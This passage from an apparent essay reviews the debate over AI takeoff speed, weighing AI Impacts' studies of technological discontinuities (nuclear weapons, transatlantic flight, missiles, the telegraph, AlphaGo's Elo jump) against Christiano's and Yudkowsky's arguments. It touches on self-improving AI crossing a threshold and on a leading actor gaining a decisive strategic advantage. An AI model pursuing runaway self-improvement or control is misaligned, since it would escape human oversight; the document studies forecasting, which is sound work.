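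The other argument is that AGI, being software, could spread to huge numbers of machines as soon as it existed. AI Impacts compared this to releasing a new audio player. It can be copied to any number of machines, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse player, and people switch gradually because they already have that one. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it can't easily create one. This is a better answer than Christiano's point about intermediate deployment times because it doesn't require guessing those times, but it only works if a slightly worse AI is already running on the machines.

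### Nuclear weapons as a test

AI Impacts offered nuclear weapons as support for the gun argument. The weapons raised explosive energy per weight by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, based on evidence it called weak.

The history doesn't fit the argument very well, though. The gun makers know what lies past 500 metres per second and spend accordingly, but according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible until a few years before their use, and nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people seem to have discovered the bomb after it was already worth building. If its cost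 per unit of destruction was close to that of ordinary bombs, careful spending up to a known threshold can't be the reason. AI Impacts also had a simpler explanation, that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones.

A critic in a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to the whole exercise, arguing that people had looked for a measure on which the atomic bomb seemed ordinary, found explosive yield per dollar, and ignored how fast everything happened.

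*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a blog post, roughly estimates that the weapons took four years to build and four more to substantially overtake conventional explosives, while the economy doubled every 20 years. On that estimate, a four-year lead was enough for a decisive strategic advantage. So even if the cost curve was smooth, one country could have dominated the rest before the economy had grown much. Smooth progress in value for money is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least for anyone worried about who ends up in control.

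Christiano did not dispute that nuclear weapons were an exception. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, his short summary of the essay, he wrote that he would be "pretty persuaded" if the case for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the case for one in nuclear weapons.

### Whether smooth precursors mean smooth effects

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2021 was to the inference that a nearly finished technology has nearly its full effect. He pointed out that two reactors with neutron multiplication factors (k) of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same machine but behave completely differently. He also noted that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower, and that nobody, as far as he knew, had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

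AI Impacts' own collection has good examples for him. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, going about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The first intercontinental missile also had to be a leap, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots just to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace noted that someone following the speed of rockets could have seen this jump coming, though that would have been little use to someone following only aeroplanes.

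The first transatlantic telegraph fits Christiano's picture better, because it was the kind of bad early version he expects. It delivered short messages far sooner than a ship could, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed within weeks.

A lot therefore depends on whether weaker AI is useful before it can do the whole job. An AI that can do half of a programmer's work saves the programmer time, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic does nothing for the crossing record. Christiano models AI research as the sum of a human contribution and a faster-growing AI contribution. Total progress speeds up as the AI contribution catches up with the human one, but it doesn't jump. He argued that if an AI could take off in a day, there would have been one years earlier that could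 take off in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off first.

Yudkowsky thought this left out thresholds and bureaucracy. In his view, an AI that can't quite improve itself is like the nuclear pile just below criticality, and regulators would keep most useful but limited AI from transforming the economy. He remarked that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Christiano doubted that every country would block factories, solar panels and data centres. His argument is stronger for ordinary economic uses, where partial help is plainly worth something. He has less evidence about self-improvement, because nobody in 2021 had seen how a system behaves on either side of Yudkowsky's threshold.

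Rob Bensinger, who joined the discussion, doubted that the history of other inventions could settle this. He argued that how much the first AGI can do depends on how general intelligence works, and that facts about early steam engines and telescopes are irrelevant to that. Rohin Shah, another participant, was willing to start from history and put the chance of a leap at around 5%. He would have raised that estimate if AGI involved something comparable to the new physics behind the nuclear bomb, but he saw no reason to think it did.

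Yudkowsky and Christiano had one AI case to argue over, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky said it had broken the trend in Go while adding very little to earlier AI techniques. Christiano estimated the size of the break from his figures that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which puts AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend by the same arithmetic that AI Impacts uses. He thought the ratings were somewhat inflated and some of the gain came from extra hardware, and settled on about ten years.

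AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate if it is at least ten years ahead of trend. Neither of the two AI trends it studied had a jump that large. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. The second trend was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling pictures. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Neither trend covers the large language models that came later, and the study did not include Go.

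On its AGI page, AI Impacts wrote that it would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI had made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Christiano explained the jump in Go by saying that hardly anyone had been working on the problem. Individual programmers had set the earlier records before DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on it. He didn't expect that to happen with AGI, because by then companies would have spent enormous sums on all the relevant technology and made the easy gains.

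His answer is essentially that jumps get rarer as more effort goes into a technology. The gap between features and performance is some evidence for this, but in 2020 Grace listed the claim among the questions her group had not yet investigated.
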